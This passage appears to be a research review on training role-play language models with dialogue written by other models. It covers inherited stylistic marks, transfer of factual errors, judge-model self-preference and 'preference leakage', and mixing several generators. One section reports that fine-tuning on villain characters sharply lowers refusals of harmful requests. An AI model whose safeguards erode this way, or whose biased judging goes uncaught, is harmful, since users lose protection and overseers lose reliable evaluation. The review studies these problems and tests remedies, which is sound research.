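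The second result is weaker evidence, because two models might also converge if they both learned from the same human dialogues. The first result shows that the generator has a clear effect, but only that the two copies differ from each other. Showing that each copy resembles its own generator would require training the classifier on the generators' text and then testing whether it can match each copy to its generator.

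In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of five models had generated the training data for GPT-2 students. The order of the parts of speech helped, while comparing the words of student and generator directly was almost useless. For example, "a faint smell of" and "the old fear of" share no content words, but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition. A classifier trained on each generator's most common four-word part-of-speech patterns picked the right generator for roughly 50% to 70% of the students' texts, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

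Newer studies found the same thing in larger students. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students tend to reproduce their own generator's sentence patterns in both mathematics and conversation, even after formatting marks that they might have copied are removed. In *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), an attribution method traced two students of GPT models back to GPT, although one student was a Qwen model and the other a Llama model.

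A strong character voice might hide such marks, since Maureen shouldn't talk like an assistant, but they are hard to remove. After another model paraphrased answers from five commercial chatbots, Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the right chatbot 91% of the time. Playing a character changes a text more than paraphrasing does, so the marks are probably fainter in role-play. OpenCharacter's speech scores suggest that the generator still has some effect.

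### Safety can change without any copying

A student can also develop a fault in training that its generator doesn't have. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each to play one character from the RoleLLM project's data, which GPT models had largely written. The original model refused 98% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the trained copies refused 75% on average. The copy playing Queen Catherine still refused 94%, but the copy playing Freddy Krueger, the killer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 24%.

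OpenAI trains its GPT models to refuse such requests, so imitation of the generator is an unlikely cause. More probably, learning to stay in character weakened the refusals the student had learned earlier. The drop in refusals also varied by student model. After training on the same ten characters, the refusal rate fell from 98% to 76% for LLaMA, from 99% to 88% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 99% to 93% for Gemma-2-9B.

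Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama models on answers to general questions and found that both human-written and model-generated answers could weaken a model's safeguards. The models trained on generated answers tended to write better, which could make any harmful answers they gave more usable.

OpenCharacter's toxicity scores improved after training, but the difference from these results may reflect how its models were trained and tested. Its students learned to play thousands of invented people under a prompt that asked them to be harmless, and the test put provocative questions to a persona instead of directly requesting harmful help. The danger seems greatest when a developer trains a model on a single villain, perhaps to correct general chatbots' tendency to play villains too gently.

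Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that finds, for each character, the training examples that pull the model towards unsafe answers. It penalises the model, on those examples only, for moving away from its original output. With ten characters, this kept LLaMA's refusal rate at 93%, and its role-play score was about the same as after ordinary training.

### Why a judge model may miss inherited faults

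If a student has inherited its generator's habits, a judge with the same habits may not penalise them. The simplest case is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text. Schaffelder and Gatt review earlier research that links this tendency to low perplexity, meaning that the judge can predict the text easily. They found that Llama-3.1-8B's median perplexity on answers to the same set of questions was 1.32 for its own, 2.60 for those of other models of similar size and 7.04 for human ones. Such a judge might well accept stock phrases and mark down the clipped, odd replies that a human author would give a character.

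A role-play model may have been trained on text written by the model that judges it. Li and colleagues call a judge's favouritism towards such a model "preference leakage", and they measured how it changes with the judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data. The table gives their scores for Mistral-7B models trained on output from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

| Relation between judge and generator | Favouritism score |
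|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Switching to a sister model therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mixing in other data also helps only in proportion to the amount added, since the score rose steadily with the share of text from the judge's model, and no share was small enough to be safe. Favouritism was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, the usual method in role-play. It fell to 5.2% when the students learned from the generators' preferences between answers, and disappeared when they were only given examples in their prompt.

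The judges favoured their own students' answers without recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers, they did about as well as guessing. The answers did differ in detectable ways, since a small classifier could tell which of three students had written each one with 82.4% accuracy. Style accounts for much of the favouritism. After another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, favouritism between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

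Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style completely in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models judged sets of story requirements that they or other models had picked from a common list, so there was no prose to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had picked each set, but returned when the sets were labelled, even falsely. Hiding the models' names is therefore a simple precaution. Removing style doesn't help in role-play, because a character's style is part of what the judge has to score.

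Li and colleagues' measure also misses biases that two judges share. It compares their verdicts, so it is zero whenever they agree, even when both favour the same student for the same bad reason. GPT-4o and LLaMA's near-zero score therefore shows that they agreed, but they could both have been wrong.

For the same reason, a panel of judges is only a partial solution. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) argues that adding judges evens out their individual quirks but leaves the biases they share. For instance, the judges' ratings of an answer's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models in 55% of comparisons, while a judge model preferred them in 59 out of 60. The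 paper links part of that preference to surface style.

A judge can also score its own family's answers higher partly because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research showing that a simple difference in scores mixes bias with real differences in quality. Correcting for favouritism therefore requires a separate measure of which answer is better.

### An experiment that would isolate inheritance

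For role-play, the basic comparison expands from two copies of one student to five, all with the same questions and character profiles. The student should be a base model, like those of Li and colleagues, and none of the generators should write the profiles. Census records could supply age, sex and occupation, and people could write the rest.

| Copy of the student | Who writes the replies | Purpose |
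|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody (no training) | Shows which faults the student already has |
| 2 | Human writers | Shows what the same training does without a generator |
| 3 | Generator A | Shows the effect of A's replies |
| 4 | Generator B, from another company | Separates A's peculiar faults from shared ones |
| 5 | Generator C, from a third company | Checks that the result doesn't depend on one pair |

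Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untrained copy writes 94% of its nurses as women. The copy trained on human replies does so for 90%, the copy trained on A's replies for 96%, and the copy trained on B's for 93%. Compared with the copy trained on human replies, A's replies add six percentage points and B's add three. Compared with the untrained copy, A's add only two, and B's seem to reduce the bias by one. Without the human control, a developer would conclude that B's data corrected the bias, even though it left most of the bias in place and human dialogue would have reduced it further.

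If the generators themselves also take the test, the share of their difference that passes to the students is

*t* = (*S*_A − *S*_B) / (*G*_A − *G*_B)

where *G* is a generator's score and *S* its student's. In OpenCharacter, *t* for speech was between 0.33 and 0.72. A value near zero would mean that the choice of generator hardly matters, not that the students inherited nothing.

The untrained copy can also help trace single sentences in the trained model's output to their source. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a method that compares how probable each sentence is for the generator and for the untrained copy. A sentence that is likely for the generator and unlikely for the untrained copy probably came from the generator. If it was likely for both and training made it likelier still, the student already had the habit and the data strengthened it. The method requires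 the generator's probabilities, so at least one generator should be an open-weight model.

Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment already had most of these parts, including an untrained model and a human control. However, it used general questions instead of characters. All the students were Llamas, and whenever a student was trained on the output of a single generator, that generator was also a Llama. The generated answers were about three times as long as the human ones, so a student trained on human text would see examples that differed in length as well as authorship. A new experiment would have to limit the length of the generators' output or compare only examples of similar length.

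Human dialogue would cost the most, but it can teach a model a good deal about how people talk. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on real tutoring sessions with models only instructed to act as pupils. The fine-tuned models came much closer to real pupils' style, while the others gave too many correct answers and seldom went off topic. But even the fine-tuned models made different pupils sound too much alike, so a control model trained on human dialogue would have faults too.

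The experiment should repeat each training run with several random seeds, and with a second student model from another family. The second student would help check whether any resemblance comes from the models sharing a family, which is unclear in OpenCharacter. By a standard rule of thumb, the test also needs about 900 nurse profiles from each copy to distinguish 93% from 96% reliably.

Women among nurses can be counted without a judge, but people should judge whether a reply sounds like Maureen or relies on a stereotype of Irish nurses, comparing answers without knowing which copy wrote them. A judge model could do most of the scoring if it came from a company that supplied neither the student nor any of the replies, and if its verdicts matched those of the human raters on a sample. Some raters should know the kind of person the character is supposed to be, since people who have only read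 about such a person are the most likely to miss a stereotype.

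## Are factual errors in generated dialogue learned too?

A model trained on generated dialogue probably picks up the generator's factual errors less easily than the generator's manner of speaking. The model can memorise a particular falsehood, but the falsehood normally has to appear in the training data more than once. It picks up a confident tone much faster. Training on unfamiliar facts, even true ones, can also make the model lose facts it learned earlier. Most of this evidence comes from short factual questions, so applying it to role-play requires some inference.

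### Four kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| False fact about the world | Maureen, the nurse, thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia | Reference works |
| False fact about the character's story | Sherlock Holmes calls Dr Watson his brother | The original stories |
| Knowledge the character could not have | A Roman senator offers to telephone | The time and place of the scene |
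| Invented detail where the source is silent | Holmes gives his mother's name as Margaret | Nothing, since Conan Doyle never names her |

An ordinary fact-check can miss knowledge a character couldn't have, because what the character says may be true. In *TimeChara* (2024), a benchmark of what characters know at a given point in their story, a model playing Harry Potter in his first year at school is asked who his wife is. The answer is in the last book, but Harry couldn't know it at eleven. A fact-check can also flag a false statement that suits the character, such as a medieval physician blaming a fever on too much bile.

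Whether an invented detail is an error depends on whether the character exists outside the dialogue. The name "Margaret" doesn't contradict the Holmes stories, but a user will reasonably assume it comes from them. The problem is worse with a historical person. Beethoven's landladies had real names even where a biography omits them, so a made-up one is almost certainly false. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) therefore compares scenes in a model-written autobiography with the documented record of the life.

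On the other hand, the generator makes no error when it invents a name for Maureen's mother, because she didn't already have one. *HAD* (2025), a project on detecting false statements, similarly counts unverifiable inventions as errors except in creative fiction. Once a detail is in the dialogue, however, contradicting it is an error, as when Maureen's mother is Bridget in one reply and Nora in the next.

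### How often do generators get facts wrong?

In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Personalized Community Question Answering* (2024), Braga, Raganato and colleagues had three models answer questions from StackExchange, a group of public question-and-answer sites, and checked the answers to 100 questions by hand. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was wrong in 41% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 36% and Phi-3-medium in 35%. This range is often quoted, but with 100 questions each figure could be off by nearly ten points either way, so the results don't show which model was best. When a user wanted the title of an Italian film about a cartoonist who turns into a cartoon, GPT-3.5 in one answer named "Il lupo perde il pelo", which is an Italian proverb, not a film.

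Those models are now old. The benchmark *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) describes naturally occurring false statements as relatively infrequent, unpredictable and different from model to model. Collecting enough of them was impractical, so the benchmark uses correct text with planted errors.

Braga and colleagues also found that search models trained on the faulty answers did about as well as those trained on human answers, and sometimes better. This gives little reason to think such errors are harmless in role-play training, because a search model only has to learn which answer belongs to which question, while a role-play model learns to reproduce the answer's words.

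*FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' error rates in character dialogue. It counted errors about established characters separately from errors about invented ones, where the model contradicts the profile or the conversation. A checker model searched a judge model's written reasoning for mentions of these errors. Because the count is indirect, it is better for comparing models than for estimating what share of a dataset's lines is false.

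In the Chinese tests, reasoning before replying improved every Qwen3 model's role-play score but also led to more errors of both kinds. Larger Qwen3 models did not reliably make fewer errors. Among models from different companies, those that scored well on role-play, such as DeepSeek-R1, were often less reliable, while GPT-4o was more reliable but scored lower. Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode had the best balance of role-play score and reliability. A developer who chooses a generator by its role-play score alone may choose one that gets more facts wrong.

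### Why little-known characters suffer more

A generator left to choose its own characters will mostly choose famous ones, because its training text mentions them more often. If it is 1,000 times as likely to name Sherlock Holmes as the detective from a forgotten serial, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises that ratio to 1,000^(1/0.7), or about 19,000 to one. A developer can avoid this by supplying a list of names, but then the generator has to write about characters its training text barely covers.

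A generator will often give a plausible answer even when it can't give the correct one. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Google's PaLM 2-S on questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt. For 36% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer. When they asked where Benedict is, for example, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. A generator asked for a minor character's birthplace is likely to do the same and pick somewhere that sounds right.

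A source text would help, but obscure characters often have only a short encyclopedia article or none. In *A Persona Dialogue Dataset of Lesser-Known Characters*, Uehara and Inaba collected dialogue for 608 characters from 96 self-published Japanese novels, 61 of which have no Wikipedia article. They chose obscure books because, with a famous character, a tester can't tell whether a model's dialogue is based on the profile or on the story in its training data.

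That memory makes a measurable difference, at least in short exchanges. *Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 famous characters with 102 invented ones, using equally detailed profiles. In interviews with one question at a time, all five models scored higher on average with the famous characters. Qwen3-235B scored 4.63 out of 5 with famous characters and 4.45 with invented ones. In conversations of 18 turns, the advantage disappeared. The scores measure how well the models played the characters, not factual accuracy, and invented characters have no outside record to check against. Still, much role-play training data consists of single questions and replies, where memory seems to matter most.

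### Style passes more easily than knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, the best-known study of what models learn from generated text. The models sounded more like ChatGPT as the amount of training data increased. When ChatGPT used a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% of the time after fine-tuning on the most data. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

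The students' factual accuracy moved in the opposite direction. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a general-knowledge test on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The drop may overstate how much knowledge the students lost. The test counts only exact matches, and a student trained on chat may give the right name within a longer answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between conversational training and this kind of test. The improvement in the last row probably came from students learning to give short answers from what they already knew, rather than from new facts, because 6,000 examples can cover only a small part of general knowledge.

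A role-play experiment from the Ditto project also separates style from knowledge. Lu and colleagues had Qwen-Chat models of four sizes, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, each write a training set. They then trained all four sizes on each set, which gave 16 students. The generator had the character's Wikipedia article in its prompt, but the student saw only a brief introduction, such as a king's name and title. GPT-4-Turbo judged whether the student was recognisable as its character among four candidates, whether its statements agreed with the source, and whether it declined questions that the character couldn't answer.

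Every student was more recognisable than its generator, even when the generator was much smaller. Students generally did worse than their generators on knowledge and declining questions. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, since only the generator could consult the article.

Comparing the students with each other is fairer. The smallest student's knowledge score improved only slightly as its generator grew from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the same generator, larger students scored higher. The 72-billion-parameter student scored 4.92 out of 10 for knowledge before training and 6.64 after training on its own dialogue. After training on the smallest model's dialogue, it did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter model trained on its own dialogue, which scored 4.97. The smallest model's dialogue therefore gave the largest student almost none of the improvement it got from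 its own, but did not lower its score to the smallest model's own 3.81.

If student models are slow to learn a generator's correct facts, they are probably slow to learn its wrong ones too. However, Lu and colleagues report average scores and don't trace individual errors from the data to the students. All their models also came from one series with nearly identical training, so generator and student may have shared many gaps in knowledge.

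### Unfamiliar facts can damage familiar ones

Generated dialogue can make a student less accurate even if every statement in it is true. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of correct answers, varying the share of facts that the model hadn't known. It learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it finally learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell, roughly according to the formula

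accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

where *k* and *u* are the numbers of familiar and unfamiliar examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are familiar and the model has learned only those, the formula gives 40.6%. Once it has learned the unfamiliar half too, accuracy drops to 36.4%.

The damage extended to facts the model had known well. When trained only on unfamiliar examples, the model answered 95.6% of questions about well-known facts correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Training on one type of question also reduced accuracy on others. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning the behaviour of answering questions without knowing the answers.

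Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found a different cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first repeated the result with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In their main example, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Without new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

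They then taught the model that fictional places lie in real countries. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. A million facts about the places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most four. The model had never seen either kind of label, so if it were simply learning to make up answers about unfamiliar places, both kinds would have lowered accuracy equally. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily as the labels became more like names, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for blended names.

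Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each fact links the representation of a subject to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the model's score for "Greece" as the location of Milan by

Δ = η*c*ρ

where η is the learning rate, *c* depends on the answers involved and ρ is the overlap between the model's representations of Bergadena and Milan. A random code overlaps less with Milan, so learning its location does less harm.

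Role-play data are full of invented people with ordinary names and real birthplaces, the kind of material that overlaps most with what the student has already learned. Whether training on it does harm probably depends on the prompt. If the prompt includes Maureen's profile, the student can copy "Cork" from there and doesn't need to memorize it. Ditto removed the profiles from its training examples so that the student would draw on its memory of the character. That may work for a king of England, but for a character missing from the student's earlier training data, it amounts to training on unfamiliar facts.

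### A memorised falsehood or a habit of answering?

A student model can memorise false statements. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned all the fictional locations, even when there were a million, but it did so over repeated training passes. Gekhman and colleagues' model had learned most of the familiar facts but only a small fraction of the unfamiliar ones at the best point to stop training. A student is therefore unlikely to learn a falsehood that appears once among OpenCharacter's 306,000 replies.

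The risk is higher when a developer trains a model to play a single person. If the generator gives Beethoven's mother the wrong occupation in scene after scene, the error is repeated often enough for the student to learn it. The student may also learn a falsehood quickly if it already assigns some probability to it, because models learn familiar answers faster.

The evidence that student models learn to guess when they don't know an answer is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues measured a large change in tone, and a student that sounds certain will mislead more people when it is wrong. But the experiment with codes and names indicates that much of the lost accuracy comes from interference between similar facts, not from learning to guess. That experiment measured only whether the model forgot facts it had known, so a model could still learn to guess about facts it never knew.

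In ordinary training, with only a few passes through the data, there is better evidence that role-play models become less reliable in general than that they copy particular falsehoods. Only part of that loss is inherited from the model that generated the dialogue. The authoritative tone comes from that model, but unfamiliar facts would make a role-play model just as unreliable if a novelist had written them.

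A direct test would be to train one student model on dialogue containing 200 false statements and another on dialogue containing 200 true but equally obscure ones. The number of false statements the first student repeats would measure memorisation. If both students made equally many new errors on other questions, the cause would be the statements' unfamiliarity rather than their falsehood.

### Teaching characters to decline

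Character-LLM's protective scenes, in which Beethoven is baffled by questions about Python, are meant to stop the model from showing knowledge its character couldn't have. Ditto produces similar examples on a large scale by pairing two characters and having the generator write questions that only one of them could answer, such as a question to Alice from *Alice in Wonderland* about the TV series *Family Guy*. After Ditto's full training, the largest model correctly judged whether to decline a question 82% of the time, up from 67%. The smallest rose from 65% to 73%.

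These examples train the student on the limits of the character's knowledge, which differ from its own. Beethoven shouldn't be able to explain Python even if the student can, and he should be able to name his mother's occupation even if the student can't. To deal with gaps in the model's own knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". Out of every 100 test questions, the resulting model answered about 59, getting 36 right and 22 wrong (figures rounded). The ordinary version answered all of them and got 43 right and 57 wrong. Avoiding 35 errors is worth losing seven correct answers, but a character who doesn't know his own mother's occupation would be absurd. Role-play data would need believable evasions, such as Beethoven refusing to discuss his family.

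*TimeChara* can test whether a character's ignorance is convincing. Its questions place the character at a stated moment and cover later events, scenes where the character was absent, and events that never happened. The judge model receives the correct time and place for each question, so it doesn't have to recall the plot. A developer could test the generator with such questions before using it to write training data. However, the benchmark uses famous series, so it provides little evidence about obscure characters, for whom errors are more likely.

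### Giving the generator a source

Grounding means giving the generator a source passage to work from. When Lu and colleagues gave their smallest Qwen model the character's article, its knowledge score rose from 3.77 to 4.40 out of 10, while its recognisability hardly changed. The gain is useful, but the score is still poor, so a small generator can get facts wrong even when the right answers are in its prompt. Rewriting existing answers, one of the two methods in OpenCharacter, also leaves the generator fewer facts to supply.

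Yu, Yu and colleagues point out in *Beyond Dialogue* that a dialogue written for a particular scene often conflicts with the predefined profile that prompted it. A student model trained on such pairs learns to ignore parts of the profile.

Grounding may even make the student less accurate. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and others, who trained one model on answers written with retrieved documents and another on answers written without them. The model trained on the document-based answers became less factual, probably because the documents introduced facts it hadn't already learned. Keeping the source passage in the student's prompt during training and use is a sensible precaution, so that the student learns to take facts from the passage rather than from memory.

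### Changing how the student trains

Some remedies leave the dialogue as it is. Gekhman and colleagues avoided most of the damage by stopping early or by removing unfamiliar facts from the training set. Such facts are harder to remove in role-play, where a single reply may contain several facts and has no reference answer.

Kaplan and colleagues tried two other methods. In self-distillation, they saved a copy of the student early in training and penalised later versions for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. In the other method, they trained only the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different parts of the text. They tested both on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, one of the collections OpenCharacter drew its questions from.

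| Training method | Factual accuracy at the end | Answers a judge model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Low-rank adaptation was no substitute. In the experiments with factual questions, it left the student almost as forgetful as ordinary fine-tuning did.

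With self-distillation, the student learned new facts almost as well as before, so it would presumably learn false ones too. With attention-only training, it learned about 1% of the new facts. That would keep out most of the generator's errors, but also most of the true facts the developer wanted to teach. This is a serious drawback for a model of Beethoven but matters much less for Maureen, because everything true about her is already in her profile.

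## Does drawing dialogue from several models reduce the problem?

Drawing dialogue from several models should weaken the faults unique to each one, but it can't remove the faults they share. The available experiments mostly fit that expectation, but none of them involves role-play, and the most detailed one doesn't measure social bias or factual accuracy.

### The averaging argument

Suppose that generators make too many of their nurses women, by ten percentage points on average, and that individual generators vary around that average. The bias of generator *i* is then

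*b*ᵢ = *c* + *d*ᵢ

where *c* is the shared part and *d*ᵢ is the part specific to that model. Across generators, the *d*ᵢ average zero and have variance *s*². A student trained on equal amounts of text from *k* generators learns the average of their distributions, so its bias is *c* plus the average of *k* values of *d*. If those values are independent, the expected squared bias is

E[*b*²] = *c*² + *s*²/*k*

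With invented values of *c* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.08, the typical bias (the square root of this expression) is 0.128 with one generator, 0.115 with two and 0.108 with four. It never falls below 0.10, however many generators the developer adds. Adding the second generator achieves almost half of the possible reduction.

The average bias stays at *c* throughout, but mixing generators reduces the risk of relying on an unusually bad one. A developer who can measure the bias may therefore do better by choosing the least biased generator than by mixing several. If the biases follow a bell curve, the least biased of four generators would have a bias of only about 0.02 on average. But the generator that does best on the balance of nurses may do worst on villains, so mixing is most useful as protection against biases nobody has measured.

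Amidei and colleagues had models generate populations, and the results illustrate both parts of the formula. GPT-3.5's population was 91% women and Llama 3.2 3B's had none, so an equal mixture of the two would be about 45% women. The mixture would still be more than 94% white.

Independence is a generous assumption, especially for two models from the same company. If the deviations correlate at ρ, then *k* generators are worth only

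*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, four generators count as 1.6. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an extreme case, in which ten forecasting agents all ran on the same model. Their errors correlated at about 0.68, which made the ten agents worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Asking one generator for ten versions of a dialogue is a similarly poor substitute for asking ten generators.

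### What happens to false statements

Mixing spreads factual errors over more facts but doesn't lower their average rate. Suppose that four generators each consistently get 200 of 1,000 facts wrong, and that each one's errors are independent of the others'. In a dataset from one generator, those 200 facts are wrong every time they appear. In an equal mixture, 20% of statements are still false, but they concern about 590 facts. False statements outnumber true ones for only about 27 of those facts.

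A student model sampled at a low temperature usually gives the most common answer it learned, so it would avoid most errors that were less common than the right answer in its training data. At temperature 1, a student that had learned the mixture of answers perfectly would still be wrong 20% of the time.

If all four generators get the same 200 facts wrong in the same way, mixing their dialogue doesn't reduce those errors. Between these extremes, the benefit depends largely on whether two generators that are both wrong about a fact give the same wrong answer. If they give different ones, the training data contains fewer examples of each wrong answer to outweigh the correct one.

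### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and the other from 349 models on HuggingFace. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33% and 13%.

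Those baselines are too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would tend to choose them too. Multiple choice also limits the number of possible wrong answers, whereas in open dialogue, two generators that don't know a minor character's birthplace can name any town.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. On HuggingFace, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. On Helm, the difference was about 2 points. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the regression by Kim and colleagues implies about 74% agreement for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Developers prefer strong generators, whose remaining errors overlap most.

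Models from different companies can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that an audit should use models' behaviour to estimate how similar they are. For a role-play developer, that would mean comparing sample dialogues before paying for a second generator.

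Drawing dialogue from several models may help less on specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A student model that learns the most common answer in a mixed dataset is in effect taking such a vote. Little-known characters are probably more like Colombian law than general knowledge in this respect, because many of the models generating the dialogue will have been trained on little text about them.

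*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) comes closer to open dialogue, because the models wrote freely. It studied inventions in code for the programming language Rust, such as modules that don't exist. Of the invented modules, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions. The paper suggests that errors about modules come from gaps in training data, while the other errors depend more on context. If the same holds for characters, mixing models would reduce errors more in details that a generator improvises during a scene than in biographical facts missing from every model's training text.

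*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation would appear even without a shared bias, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for all three models. When something surprising happens, any sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction.

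Combining models from the same family helps least. In the factual test *HalluScore* (2026), two Qwen models had a 70% overlap in the questions on which they made things up, and two DeepSeek models had a 66% overlap. Turning on reasoning didn't make much difference either, as Grok 4 with and without it had a 67% overlap.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

Dialogue usually has no single right answer, so shared habits matter as well as shared errors. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models and collected 50 answers per request. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scored their similarity on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending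 on the pair. Some answers shared whole phrases. For example, when asked to advertise phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring true diversity. They compared the similarity between models' answers with that of answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The lowest similarity Jiang and colleagues reported between models could therefore come from models with quite different ideas.

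An effect remained after this correction. Pairs of answers to the same request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, compared with 90.2% in the original team's data.

Whether that is a bias depends on what people would write, and neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Either way, a developer who mixes these models will get many river metaphors. If the same is true of characters, four generators might all produce the same kindly nurse in different words.

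### Four generators against one

Schaffelder and Gatt directly tested the effect of using several generators. They started with Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions with answers written by people, and set aside a tenth for testing. For the single-source data, a Llama model answered all the remaining questions. For the multi-source data, they split the same questions at random among four models. They used the human answers as a control.

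They repeated this with three sizes of generator.

| Size | Generators |
|---|---|
| Small | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Falcon3-10B |
| Medium | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large, Command R+ |
| Large | Llama-3.1-405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 |

The students were Llama-3.1-8B, which learned only from small generators, and Llama-3.1-70B, which learned from all three sizes in separate runs.

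Their main measure was perplexity, which for a text of *N* words or word pieces is

exp[−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)]

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means the model was on average as unsure as if it had to choose between four equally likely words. The table gives the results for the 8B student. Lexical diversity runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when an answer repeats fewer words and short phrases. Self-preference is the extra preference the student gives to Llama's own news summaries when it acts as a judge.

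| Training data | Perplexity on human answers | Lexical diversity within answers | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 | 75.1 | 0.258 |
| One generator | 11.04 | 73.1 | 0.193 |
| Four generators | 6.88 | 75.5 | 0.159 |
| Human writers | 4.34 | 76.6 | −0.013 |

Training on dialogue from one generator made the student worse at predicting human text than it was before training, while training on dialogue from four made it better. Using four generators closed about 62% of the gap between the student trained on one generator and the student trained on human text. With the 70B student, it closed between 42% and 66% of the gap, depending on the size of the generators.

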